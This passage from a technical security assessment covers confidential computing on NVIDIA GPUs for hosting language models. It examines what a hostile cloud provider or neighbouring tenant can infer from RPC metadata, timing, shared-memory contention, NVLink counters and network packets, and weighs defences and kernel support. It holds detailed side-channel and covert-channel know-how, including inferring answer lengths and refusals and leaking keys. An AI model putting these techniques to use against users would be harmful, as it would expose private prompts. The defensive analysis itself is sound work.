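If the provider records all of these fields while the company runs its model, it will see a burst of RPCs whenever the serving software starts, and a series of wipe commands when the software stops and releases its memory. From these the provider can tell when the company restarts the service or replaces the model, and perhaps when the software crashes. It can't read any of the prompts, answers or weights.

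It might also estimate the size of the model from the amount of memory that SEC2 wipes, although counting the encrypted bytes that crossed PCIe when the company loaded the weights would have been more direct. Serving programs tend to reserve most of the GPU's memory at the start and manage it themselves, so individual conversations may not cause any wiping.

The RPC headers reveal more about individual requests if CUDA makes an RPC for every program launch, as Asad and Grunseid believe. If CUDA rarely calls the kernel driver, as Gu and colleagues report, the sequence number should hardly change while the model answers prompts.

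If Asad and Grunseid are right, the sequence number is a running count of the model's launches. If the model needs 200 launches to produce one token and the number rises by 60,000 during a request, the provider can work out that the answer had about 300 tokens. The provider may also be able to get this figure by counting the small encrypted messages that carry the tokens back to the CVM, but the sequence number would let it check the result and would also include launches that produced no output.

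The sequence number could also settle the disagreement. A researcher could record its value, launch a trivial GPU program 10,000 times, and read it again. A rise of about 10,000 would confirm one RPC per launch, and a rise of a few dozen would rule it out. The company could run this test in its own CVM, because the driver there can read the same headers.

### Encrypting the metadata

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers of the command and status queues along with the payloads, as well as the exposed fields of SEC2's queue. They don't estimate the overhead.

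Encrypting the message headers should add little work. The tag has to stay readable, which leaves 32 bytes, or two AES blocks, to encrypt. The driver already encrypts 253 blocks in every slot, so two more would add less than 1%. The header would also need its own tag, because the receiver has to read the element count before it can determine how much to decrypt.

The pointers would be more awkward to encrypt. Each is a single number that one side updates and the other checks repeatedly. With encryption, every update would need its own tag and initialization vector, and every check would require a decryption. Alternatively, the two sides could drop the shared pointers and look for the next valid message in the next slot.

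Even with encryption, the host could work out the element count by comparing the slots from one moment to the next and counting how many had changed. To prevent this, the driver would have to make all messages the same size, though the host could still count the messages. If every message filled 16 slots, the queue would hold only three at a time, and the driver would have to encrypt up to 16 times as much data for a short command.

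For a company worried mainly about tampering, verifying the fields matters more than hiding them. AES-GCM can verify them with little overhead by including them in the data that the authentication tag covers, as the driver already does with the sequence number. This protection matters most for SEC2's completion signals, because the driver currently cannot verify them.

### NVIDIA's response and later drivers

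Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their 2026 paper doesn't mention a reply. NVIDIA may not consider readable RPC headers a flaw, since it promises to protect a customer's "application code and data" and the headers are neither. That argument would be harder to make for an unverified report that memory is clean, because prompts left in memory are customer data.

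The researchers tested driver versions 550 and 570. NVIDIA's release notes for version 580, from August 2025, still list bounce buffers for the single-GPU modes of Hopper, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000. According to Gu and colleagues, the notes for version 590 describe the same arrangement for Hopper and Blackwell. The shared memory where the researchers found the leaks was therefore still in use, although NVIDIA could have started encrypting the headers in it without changing the notes' description.

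A company can check this in the open-source code of the driver version it plans to install. The function that sends RPCs shows where encryption begins, and the GSP must use the same format to read the messages. If encryption still starts after the 48-byte header, the host can still read the sequence number and the element count. For SEC2's semaphores, a sign of a fix would be a new key for traffic from SEC2 to the driver, or a copy engine that encrypts the signals for SEC2. The company should also ask NVIDIA whether any security bulletin since version 570 covers these findings.

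## Measuring what timing reveals

Even if NVIDIA encrypted every RPC header, the host could still see when each message arrived and how long the GPU took to answer. Anyone who sees the company's network traffic can also time its work, and other customers on the same server may be able to as well. Each of these observers can measure different things, and only some of the published attacks apply to a GPU in confidential mode.

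### Timing transfers through the GSP

Gu and colleagues looked for a timing signal in the transfers that the driver makes through the GSP. The driver requests each transfer with an RPC, so the host can time the gap between the request and the reply.

On an H100 in confidential mode, the researchers timed all 4,394 such transfers over the lifetime of one CVM, of which 453 were reads and 3,941 were writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the RPC itself took up most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so anyone who can time a transfer can make a good guess at whether it is 4,096 bytes or in the 8 to 256 byte range.

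This signal reveals only size. The researchers didn't recover any prompts, answers or weights from it, and those normally travel through CUDA and the copy engines instead. They measured the timings inside the CVM, with a modified driver. A host would have to watch the queues from outside, which would probably give noisier measurements.

The host may be able to learn these sizes without timing the transfers. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the original message, so the host could compare the staging buffer before and after a transfer and count the bytes that changed. Timing would matter more if NVIDIA hid the sizes in the buffer but larger transfers still took longer.

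### Converting an error rate into bits

Information theory gives a way to measure how much an attacker learns from each transfer. Suppose that small and large transfers are equally likely, and that the attacker guesses the size from the time and is wrong with probability e, whichever size it was. Before the guess, the attacker lacks one bit of information. After it, the remaining uncertainty is

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

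so the attacker has learned 1 − H(e) bits. With an error rate of 10%, H(0.1) is 0.469, and each transfer gives away 0.531 bits. The error rates below are invented, since Gu and colleagues don't report one:

| Error rate | Bits per transfer | Bits from 1,000 independent transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 919 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 531 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 278 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 29 |
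| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A real driver would leak less. If 95% of its transfers were small, even a perfect clock would reveal only 0.286 bits per transfer, because the attacker could already guess the size of most of them. If the driver made the same transfers in the same order at every start-up, the host could record them on its own GPU and would learn nothing new by timing the company's GPU.

The 531 bits also describe transfer sizes, not the contents of a prompt. They help the host only to the extent that the sizes depend on something secret.

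### Noise, constant time and padding

Gu and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA either make RPCs take constant time or add random noise to their timing. Constant time is the stronger defence, because an attacker can average out the noise.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small transfer takes 100 microseconds and a large one takes 110. NVIDIA adds a random delay that varies with a standard deviation of 50 microseconds. The noise now swamps the difference of 10 microseconds, and an attacker who times one transfer is wrong 46% of the time. But if the attacker averages n transfers of the same size, the standard deviation of the average is only 50/√n:

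| Transfers averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 microseconds | 46% |
| 100 | 5 microseconds | 16% |
| 400 | 2.5 microseconds | 2.3% |
| 900 | 1.7 microseconds | 0.1% |

To average out noise in timing measurements, the attacker needs to measure the same event many times. A host can often do this by restarting the CVM, or by signing up as a customer and sending one prompt hundreds of times. The host can't make another customer repeat a prompt, so noise protects one-off events better than repeated ones.

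With constant time, the GSP would hold back every reply until 110 microseconds had passed. Both sizes would then average 110 microseconds, however many transfers the attacker timed. Constant time would also add less delay here. Random delays with that much variation would have to average roughly 150 microseconds, because a delay can't be negative, while constant time adds at most 10. The limit is hard to choose, though. If some transfers overrun it, the timing difference returns, and if it is set very high, every transfer is slow.

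Padding hides the size of a transfer, and NVIDIA could add it with little overhead. Padding an 8-byte transfer to 4,096 bytes makes it 512 times as large, but if the driver had padded all 4,394 transfers in the experiment to that size, they would have totaled only 18 MB over the CVM's whole lifetime.

Hiding the length of an answer adds more overhead. If answers average 300 tokens and the limit is 1,000, the service would have to send more than three times as many messages to make every answer look like the longest. It might also need to give the GPU dummy work so that the host couldn't tell when the real answer ended. As a compromise with less overhead, the service could round every answer up to 250, 500 or 1,000 tokens. The host would then learn at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, from the length of each answer.

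### Whether slow crossings are easier to observe

Confidential mode slows traffic between the CPU and the GPU in ways that might help an observer. Yin and Wang measured a setup time of about 330 microseconds for each copy to a Blackwell GPU, and found that copies within one CUDA context, a program's working environment on the GPU, don't overlap. A 32-byte copy from the GPU took 40 microseconds when the program used one stream of work and 39 when it used sixteen. With confidential mode off, the same increase in streams cut the time from 17 microseconds to 13. The pattern was the same on an H200.

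Programs normally start a copy and continue with other work while it runs. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode, the CPU thread that starts the copy has to wait until the copy finishes.

Yin and Wang studied speed, so any conclusion about what a host can observe is an inference. Serialized crossings should be easier to count, because a host that checked the staging buffer every few microseconds would have time to notice each one and wouldn't have to separate simultaneous copies. When the model serves a single user, the gaps between crossings would show how fast it produces tokens.

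The slow setup should also make it harder for the host to judge a prompt's size from how long it takes to copy. At the 11.26 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured on a B300, a 4,000-byte prompt takes about 0.36 microseconds to transfer, on top of 330 microseconds of setup. A prompt ten times as long would add only about 3 microseconds, or 1%, to the total. The host could estimate the size better from the amount of ciphertext.

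A busy service would be harder to follow. Serving software usually computes the next token for many users in one step and may return them all in one message. The host could then count the steps, but it would have to work out which user's answer had ended. Software that opens several contexts to regain speed would also produce overlapping crossings.

A company with its own server could test this by sending prompts of known length, having the host log every change in the staging buffer, and calculating how often the length of the answer can be guessed correctly from the log. It should repeat the test with as many simultaneous users as it expects in practice.

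### Performance counters and developer mode

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Counters can reveal much more than timing. For example, if a model always made the same number of memory accesses per token, an observer could divide the total number of accesses by that number to get the length of the answer.

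Developers still need the counters to speed up their programs, so NVIDIA offers a developer mode called CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption and the staging buffers but makes the counters available again. A service in this mode would behave almost exactly as in normal confidential mode, so a company could easily leave it on by mistake. The company should use developer mode only with test prompts, and before real users connect, its verifier should reject any GPU that reports being in this mode.

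Disabling the counters doesn't stop attacks that use ordinary timing. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues attacked a program that shared a GPU with theirs. The two programs took turns on the GPU, and the researchers timed an empty loop to measure how long the other program's turns lasted. From the pattern, they identified which of 20 neural networks the other program was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.) With other programs running in the background, the average fell to 73.7%.

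The tests covered three GPU generations, Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, none of which has the full version of confidential mode. In NVIDIA's single-GPU confidential mode, one CVM has the whole GPU, so the GPU can't alternate between the company's program and another customer's. The attack would therefore need a hostile program inside the company's CVM.

### Another customer on a neighbouring GPU

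A provider may rent GPUs in the same server to different customers. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that one customer can learn about a language model on a GPU it can't access. The attacker needs no administrator rights and sends nothing to the model.

The two GPUs have separate memory of their own, but both also use the server's main memory through the same memory controller. The attack works like this:

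1. The attacker reserves some main memory and has its own GPU read it repeatedly, timing the reads.
2. The victim's GPU writes data to main memory. The server often has to look up where each page lies, and the tables for this are also in main memory.
3. These writes and lookups compete with the attacker's reads and slow them down.
4. The attacker measures how long the slowdown lasts. A longer slowdown means a longer answer.

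The evidence that the lookups contribute to the slowdown is fairly strong. At a constant 4 GB/s, writes spread over many pages slowed the attacker's reads, while writes that reused a few pages didn't. The effect disappeared when the researchers switched off the IOMMU, which performs the lookups, and returned when they switched it back on. The slowdown also depends on the memory controller. A victim on the same controller added 336 nanoseconds to a typical 845-nanosecond read, while a victim on another controller added 0.3 nanoseconds.

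In the main test, Song and colleagues ran five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and kept part of each model in main memory. They learned the relation between duration and answer length from one run and used it to estimate the lengths in a new one. When the researchers set the answer lengths themselves, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of up to 0.99, where 1 means that the estimates put every answer in the right order. When a model ended its answers on its own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

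The attacker also has to recognize where each answer begins and ends. It did so in only six of nine new runs of the three larger models, and the correlations exclude the three failed runs. Requests less than about a second apart merged into one. The attack also failed when the server's memory was otherwise idle, although the attacker could create the necessary load.

The researchers then tried to detect refusals, which are often shorter than ordinary answers. They scored the attack by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers, where 50% is no better than guessing:

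| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.5% on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% and 82% in two runs; the third failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two runs failed; the third was no better than guessing |
| Mistral-7B | No signal, because the model refused only 2 of 22 prompts |

An attacker who detects a refusal learns that a user asked for something the model treats as forbidden, which could be damaging in itself. But the attack depends on how a given model tends to respond, and it worked best on the smallest model.

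None of the three test machines that Song and colleagues describe was running in confidential mode. The attack would work in that mode only if transfers through a staging buffer caused the same slowdown. They might not, since the researchers found no signal from transfers through an ordinary bounce buffer. If a buffer keeps reusing the same pages, the GPU may never touch enough different ones. The buffers in confidential mode could be larger or work differently, so the attack needs to be tested there.

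The victim's GPU would also have to write steadily to main memory at more than about 2 GB/s. Confidential mode allows that rate, but there is little reason to write that much when the model fits in GPU memory. The researchers also tested vLLM, a common serving program, with an add-on called LMCache that moves parts of the KV cache to main memory in short bursts. In that test, the attacker couldn't tell whether the model was working or idle.

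The attack matters because it might give an ordinary customer a view similar to the one a hostile provider can already get by watching the staging buffer directly. A company worried about that can ask for a memory controller it doesn't share with anyone.

Song and colleagues also tested padding, by having the victim spread its writes over a constant 256 MiB of memory. An attacker who had adapted to the defence could distinguish two workloads only 47% of the time, down from 96%. They don't claim that the defence has low overhead, since the victim has to keep writing to all that memory.

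### Another customer on the same GPU

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) attacked a GPU that customers share. They used NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the GPU into partitions, each with its own computing units and memory. The attacker and the victim each had a partition and a container, but both used the same driver.

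When a program on the GPU reads the same region of CPU memory 256 times, the driver moves a page from that region into GPU memory. On a quiet machine, the program can make another 20 to 30 reads before the move happens. If the driver is busy with another customer's work, the move takes longer. An attacker can track how busy the victim keeps the driver by triggering repeated moves and counting the extra reads before each one.

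The researchers recorded each of 20 language models 100 times, for about 48 seconds each time. A classifier identified the correct model in about 94% of recordings, compared with 5% for guessing. When they trained it on recordings from one provider's machine and tested it on another's, it was right 72% of the time, which is still accurate enough to help an attacker who can't train the classifier on the victim's server.

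They also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested this on one small model, Gemma 3 1B, using 20 short prompts, one request at a time, and answers of at most 128 tokens. The method measures input and output together, and the output takes most of the time, although the paper's abstract describes the result as an estimate of prompt length.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and said that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the connection between the GH200's two chips. The researchers reply, correctly, that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink, because the delay comes from the driver.

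The paper describes ordinary containers and doesn't mention confidential mode. The attack would work in that mode only if two customers shared both a GPU and a driver. In the pass-through modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each GPU belongs to one CVM, which runs its own driver. On the H100, NVIDIA has also reused the registers of the access counters for the fault pointer, so these automatic moves may not work the same way in confidential mode.

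The type of CPU offers less protection than it used to. The GH200's Arm CPU doesn't meet the requirements in NVIDIA's 2025 white paper, but NVIDIA has since added the Grace Blackwell NVL72, which also has Arm CPUs. A company that rents part of such a system should ask whether any other customer shares its GPUs or its driver.

Both papers also demonstrate covert channels, in which a program on the victim's side deliberately sends signals to the attacker. An attacker might plant such a program in a software library that the company uses. Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second with almost no errors, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. At the slower rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds, and leaking 100 GB of weights would take more than 1,200 years. At the faster rate, the key would take a fraction of a second and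 the weights about three years. If these channels worked in confidential mode, they would threaten keys and short prompts far more than the weights of a large model.

### Network traffic

An attacker can also learn about prompts without access to the server. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. TLS encrypts each piece, but the encrypted packet is about as long as the text plus a fixed amount. Someone watching the connection can record the size of every packet and the time between packets.

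*Whisper Leak* (2025) uses this record to infer the topic of a user's prompt. A classifier learns the patterns that answers on a topic tend to produce and looks for them in encrypted traffic. The attack works against several providers, including some that group tokens before sending them, so grouping alone isn't a sufficient defence.

The paper contrasts this with an earlier attack by Carlini and Nasr on speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a large model. A small model usually guesses several tokens, and the large model checks them together. Predictable text therefore comes out faster, so the timing reveals something about the content.

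Confidential mode can't prevent any of this, because the packets leave the server after the GPU and the CVM have processed the data. The provider sees all of them, and the user's employer or internet company may too. For the users in the example, this is a more immediate danger than the timing of GSP transfers, because it reveals something about the prompt itself and the attacker only has to watch the traffic.

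Later work has added attacks by the service's own users. Song and colleagues describe SpliceLeak, in which a customer recovers another user's prompt by sending requests and timing the first token of each reply. The service reuses stored computations from earlier prompts, so some replies start sooner. The company can prevent this attack by never reusing one user's stored computations for another. *When Agents Handle Secrets* lists leakage from models that generate text token by token as an open problem for confidential computing.

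The company can make its network traffic much less informative by sending packets of one size at fixed intervals. Suppose it sends 256 bytes every tenth of a second. An answer of 1,200 characters that takes 12 seconds to write would need 120 packets, or about 31,000 bytes. That is about 26 times the size of the text, but still smaller than a small photograph. The number of packets would still show how long the answer took, so the company would also have to keep sending empty packets until the transmission reached one of a few standard lengths.

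## Assessing systems with several GPUs or encrypted PCIe links

So far, the company's model has fitted on one GPU, but many models are too large for that. A model with 397 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 397 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. The company would need at least five H100s to hold the parameters, plus memory for users' KV caches.

Companies often split such a model by tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of every layer. Each GPU computes part of a layer's result, and the GPUs then exchange and add up these parts in a step called an all-reduce. The parts are activations, the intermediate values that the model computes from a prompt. Someone with both the activations and the model might be able to recover the text, so the link that carries the activations needs protection.

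That link also has to be fast. Suppose the model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers of two bytes. A 1,000-token prompt produces about 16 MB of activations per layer, or 1.3 GB in all. Yin and Wang found that when NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, was switched off on a confidential B300 server, traffic between GPUs fell back to an ordinary network path at about 10 MB/s. Moving 1.3 GB takes over two minutes at that speed and less than 3 milliseconds at the 510 GB/s they measured over NVLink.

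### One GPU, eight Hopper GPUs, or part of a Blackwell server

A tenant with a single confidential GPU has no NVLink traffic to protect. An attacker tapping the server's links can reach only PCIe, where the data is already encrypted.

For larger models on Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that it works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. One CVM gets all eight GPUs. The mode still encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs, but not traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA made it generally available with CUDA 12.8.

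Protected PCIe keeps other customers away from the NVLink traffic by giving the whole set of GPUs to one tenant. Someone who taps the wires between a GPU and a switch, or takes over a switch, can still read activations in plaintext. In its stated goal for basic physical attacks, NVIDIA mentions PCIe and DDR but not NVLink. Tapping NVLink would probably take custom equipment because it is NVIDIA's own protocol, whereas PCIe analyzers are common. A company that distrusts the provider's technicians should still treat these wires as exposed. It should also ask whether attestation covers the four switches, because they handle plaintext.

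Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, so several tenants can share one set of switches. Each tenant gets a partition of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

| | Single GPU | Protected PCIe (Hopper) | Several GPUs (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant receives | 1 GPU | 8 GPUs | 2, 4 or 8 GPUs |
| NVLink traffic | None | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Other tenants on the switches | Not applicable | No | Possibly |
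| Visible to someone tapping NVLink | Nothing | Activations | Ciphertext, its amount and timing |
| Visible to a hostile switch | Nothing | Activations | The same as a tap, if only the GPUs hold the keys |

The condition in the last cell matters because NVIDIA's white paper doesn't explain where the encryption begins and ends. If a switch decrypted each message and encrypted it again for the next link, a hostile switch could read everything. One piece of evidence suggests that the switches don't do this. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks multicast, in which a switch copies one message to several GPUs. NVIDIA would have to block it if each pair of GPUs had its own key, because only one receiver could decrypt the copied message. There could be other reasons for the block, so the company should ask NVIDIA.

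### What NVLink encryption costs and leaves visible

Asad and Grunseid measured how much the encryption slows data transfers on four B200s. Bulk copies by the copy engines lost about 11% of their speed, and copies by the GPU's compute units lost about 18%. A small write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The speed of an all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16%, although their table gives it as 10%.

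The loss is much smaller in normal service. With a 229-billion-parameter model, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, confidential mode reduced output by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs reached 14.4%. Longer answers reduce the percentage loss because the GPUs exchange activations for the whole prompt at once, which fills the links, but for only one new token at a time while generating an answer.

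Even with encryption, anyone who can measure traffic at a switch could see a large burst for the prompt and a regular series of small bursts for the answer, and might estimate the length of each.

Expert parallelism, another way to split a model across GPUs, could reveal more than tensor parallelism. Some models contain many expert networks and send each token to only a few of them, and expert parallelism places these experts on different GPUs. Asad and Grunseid recommend it over tensor parallelism because it puts less encrypted traffic on NVLink. But the choice of experts depends on the token, so the amount of data sent to each GPU depends on what the user wrote, whereas traffic under tensor parallelism depends mostly on length. Mixing many users' requests would blur the pattern. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang tested for this leak. A company with very sensitive prompts might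 reasonably choose tensor parallelism even though it is slower.

A model too large for one server has to send activations between servers. Network cards can normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, according to Asad and Grunseid. The activations have to go from the GPU to its CVM, across the network to another CVM, and then to that CVM's GPU. NVLink encryption doesn't cover this route, so the company has to make sure its own software encrypts the network traffic.

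### Partitions on a B300 server

Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-computing vendor Phala, tested partitions on an eight-GPU B300 server in 2026. The Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the switches before a CVM starts. It offered 15 partitions: one with eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

These fixed sizes affect how many GPUs the company has to rent. Its 397 GB model would fit on two B300s, which had about 287 GB each in these tests. The model would need three B200s, which have 183 GB usable each, so the company would have to rent four if the same sizes applied.

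The two-GPU partition passed the most tests. Each GPU could reach the other's memory, the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, and copies ran at 510 GB/s inside the CVM. Two such tenants ran at the same time, and each saw only its own GPUs. Four-GPU tenants also started in pairs, their links were healthy, and their GPUs passed attestation, but Yin and Wang ran no GPU programs on them. A bug in the host's Fabric Manager prevented them from running GPU programs on the eight-GPU partition. They had the server for a limited time, and they didn't test an all-reduce on any partition or compare NVLink speed with confidential mode off.

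Asad and Grunseid fill part of this gap by serving models and training others on all eight GPUs of a B200 server. The more serious limitation for a buyer is that nobody tested isolation by trying to send data from one partition to another or to misprogram the switches. Each tenant saw only its own GPUs, which shows that the partitions work in normal operation.

### The switch settings that a tenant can't check

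A tenant on the B300 server can check the CPU's evidence, each GPU's report, and whether its NVLink connections look healthy from inside the CVM. It can't check which version of the Fabric Manager is running, how the provider configured it, or what routes it programmed into the switches. Yin and Wang call this the fabric-attestation gap. Because of this gap, a tenant with several GPUs depends on host software in a way that a tenant with one GPU doesn't.

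How dangerous this is depends on which GPUs can obtain the encryption key. Suppose the provider reroutes traffic between the company's two GPUs to a third GPU under the provider's control. If only the company's GPUs hold the key, the third GPU receives ciphertext, and the provider only interrupts the service. But if a GPU agrees on a key with whichever GPU the Fabric Manager presents as its partner, the third GPU could obtain a key this way and read the activations.

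Neither team explains how the GPUs agree on their keys. The company should ask NVIDIA which component creates the keys and whether each GPU verifies that its partner belongs to the same CVM. If the answers are satisfactory, the gap would mainly threaten availability and expose traffic patterns.

Routes can also be wrong by accident. Yin and Wang found that old partition settings, which the Fabric Manager had failed to clear, caused errors in the CVM. A provider should check the state of the switches before starting each tenant's CVM. Yin and Wang suggest running the Fabric Manager in an attestable virtual machine and signing the routes, so that tenants can check for themselves.

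Protected PCIe may avoid this dependence. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA says the mode passes through four NVSwitches along with the eight GPUs, which suggests that the CVM controls the switches. If so, a Hopper tenant controls its switches but has unencrypted links, while the host controls the switches on Blackwell, where the links are encrypted.

### NVBleed and activity on NVLink

The best public evidence that NVLink traffic reveals what a program is doing comes from older GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) attacked a server with eight P100s and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. Neither had NVSwitches, NVLink encryption or confidential mode.

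Researchers found two sources of leakage on links between GPUs. The first is contention. A spy program repeatedly copies 256 bytes between two GPUs and times each copy. The copies take longer when another program uses the same link, even if that program moves only 4 bytes. The second is a set of performance counters that report how many bytes have crossed a link, including other programs' bytes.

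When spy and victim ran in the same virtual machine, the spy could often identify the victim's program from timing alone. On two V100s, it identified which of 18 scientific programs and neural networks was running with an F1 score of 96.8%. When the victim was spread over eight GPUs, the score fell to 73.4%, or 85.4% if the spy could also read the counters.

The attack across virtual machines relied on the counters rather than timing because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the spy can't cause contention with a victim in another virtual machine. The spy installs an older driver in its own virtual machine that lets it read the counters. In their test, two virtual machines had two V100s each, and an unused link joined one virtual machine's GPUs to the other's. The victim was rendering cartoon characters. The spy's counters rose and fell with the victim's traffic, even though none of that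 traffic used the link between the two virtual machines. The spy used this pattern to identify which of 50 characters the victim was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.6%.

This doesn't prove that one Google customer could spy on another, because Zhang and colleagues rented a single four-GPU machine and created both virtual machines inside it. They also assumed that an attacker could get onto the same physical server as the victim.

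Encryption wouldn't stop either leak. It hides what the bytes contain, but the counters record how many there are, and contention depends on when they move. Confidential mode would help more, since it disables the performance counters. However, the spy reads the counters on its own GPU, so the company's setting protects it only if its neighbours' GPUs also have their counters off. Before renting part of a Blackwell server, the company should ask whether the provider lets customers outside confidential mode use the same switches. Confidential mode's restrictions on GPU timers wouldn't prevent the contention attack either, because Zhang and colleagues used the CPU's clock.

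Under Protected PCIe, the company has no neighbour on NVLink. On Blackwell, the neighbour's GPUs connect to the company's GPUs only through switches, which may or may not leak in the same way. Someone with two partitions could test this by running a model in one while timing copies and reading any available counters in the other.

### Letting the GPU into the CVM's memory

Two standards would let a GPU use the CVM's private memory without a staging buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a CVM inspect a device and admit it to the protected environment.

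Both need a security manager that the host doesn't control. On AMD's version, SEV-TIO, this is firmware on a separate processor. On Intel's, TDX Connect, it is software in a protected mode of the CPU, according to the Linux pull request *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*. Admitting a GPU would go roughly like this:

1. The security manager authenticates the GPU and installs encryption keys at both ends of the PCIe link.
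2. The host assigns the GPU to the CVM, which has the GPU's configuration locked so that the host can't change it.
3. The CVM checks the GPU's certificates, its firmware measurements, and a report on the address ranges through which the CVM will control it.
4. The CVM accepts the GPU, which can now read and write the CVM's private memory directly.

The CPU and the GPU must both support the standards. Many servers also have a PCIe switch between the two, and Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the switch has to let IDE traffic through.

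Link encryption alone would do little against a hostile host. It would hide message headers from a recording device on the PCIe wires, but the data would still pass through the staging buffer, where the host can see the same headers. A provider that advertises "PCIe encryption" may be offering only this. The exposures described earlier would disappear only with full admission through TDISP, and even then not all of them:

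| Exposure with staging buffers | After full admission through TDISP |
|---|---|
| The host measures encrypted prompts and answers in the buffer | Gone, if the driver moves them to private memory |
| The host reads or changes RPC pointers, sequence numbers and element counts | Gone, on the same condition |
| The host forges SEC2's report that it has wiped memory | Gone, on the same condition |
| The host reads the fault pointer and other GPU registers | Depends on which registers only the CVM can reach |
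| Someone on the PCIe wires counts and times messages | Remains |
| Another customer times the server's main memory | Probably remains, since the GPU still uses that memory |
| Network packets reveal the length of an answer | Remains |
| Weights are unencrypted inside the GPU | Remains |

The condition in the first three rows matters in practice. In a March 2026 discussion among kernel developers, Williams (2026), replying to *Stop forcing SWIOTLB for TDISP devices*, agreed that an admitted device keeps its access to shared memory. A driver could therefore move prompts and weights to private memory but leave its queues in shared memory. An auditor should check where each queue is before assuming that TDISP protects it.

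Direct access also creates a risk, because an admitted GPU with faulty or malicious firmware might read anything in the CVM's private memory, including the keys for users' TLS connections. With staging buffers, such a GPU can read only what the CVM sends it. The company would therefore have to complete attestation before accepting the GPU. In Arm's proposed version, described in *coco/TSM* (Kumar, 2026), the CVM enables direct memory access only after attestation succeeds.

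### What is available in late 2026

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes don't list a multi-GPU confidential mode for Blackwell. By May and June 2026, two teams (Yin and Wang, and Asad and Grunseid) were running one with driver version 595.

NVIDIA's white paper is unclear about whether TDISP is available yet. In one part, Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as an alternative to staging buffers on Blackwell, given a compatible CPU and supported firmware and drivers. Near the end, they describe it as a future feature. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was "not yet shipping" on their B200 system.

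Linux has only part of what TDISP needs. Version 6.19 added PCIe link encryption, with a driver for AMD's SEV-TIO, but left giving devices access to private memory for later, according to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*. Williams (2025), who works at Intel, wrote in December that much remained to be done just to "reach the starting line" for confidential devices.

AMD's next patches came in February 2026. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) lists four phases: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, secure access to memory and registers, and device attestation. His patches belong to the second. Because attestation comes last, a provider that builds its own kernel from unfinished patches might offer direct access without the standard checks. The company should ask which phases the kernel includes.

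Intel is further behind. In March, Xu (2026) proposed link encryption for TDX Connect in a separate patch series, also called *PCI/TSM*, and hoped to get it into Linux 7.1. Developers were still discussing the patches in July. The Linux kernel log for confidential-computing drivers up to 18 August 2026 includes other TDX improvements, such as updating Intel's TDX module without a reboot, but no link encryption for TDX Connect.

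| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Single GPU with staging buffers | Available on Hopper and Blackwell |
| Protected PCIe | Available on eight-GPU Hopper servers |
| Several Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink | Working in independent tests on the B200 and B300 |
| PCIe link encryption in Linux | Included for AMD; proposed for Intel, and not in the kernel by mid-August 2026 |
| TDISP admission in Linux | Patches for AMD and Arm under review in early 2026 |
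| NVIDIA GPUs with TDISP | Announced, but missing from the B200 system tested in June 2026 |
| Confidential mode on Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Added by NVIDIA in October 2026 |
| Confidential mode on Vera Rubin NVL72 | Listed by NVIDIA; Amazon has rented out Vera Rubin systems since 1 December 2026 |

The last two rows concern racks of 72 GPUs connected by NVLink, which let the company serve a much larger model. NVLink encryption is more important in these racks because the links run through cables between separate trays, and a technician can reach those cables more easily than links that run across a circuit board, as in an eight-GPU server.

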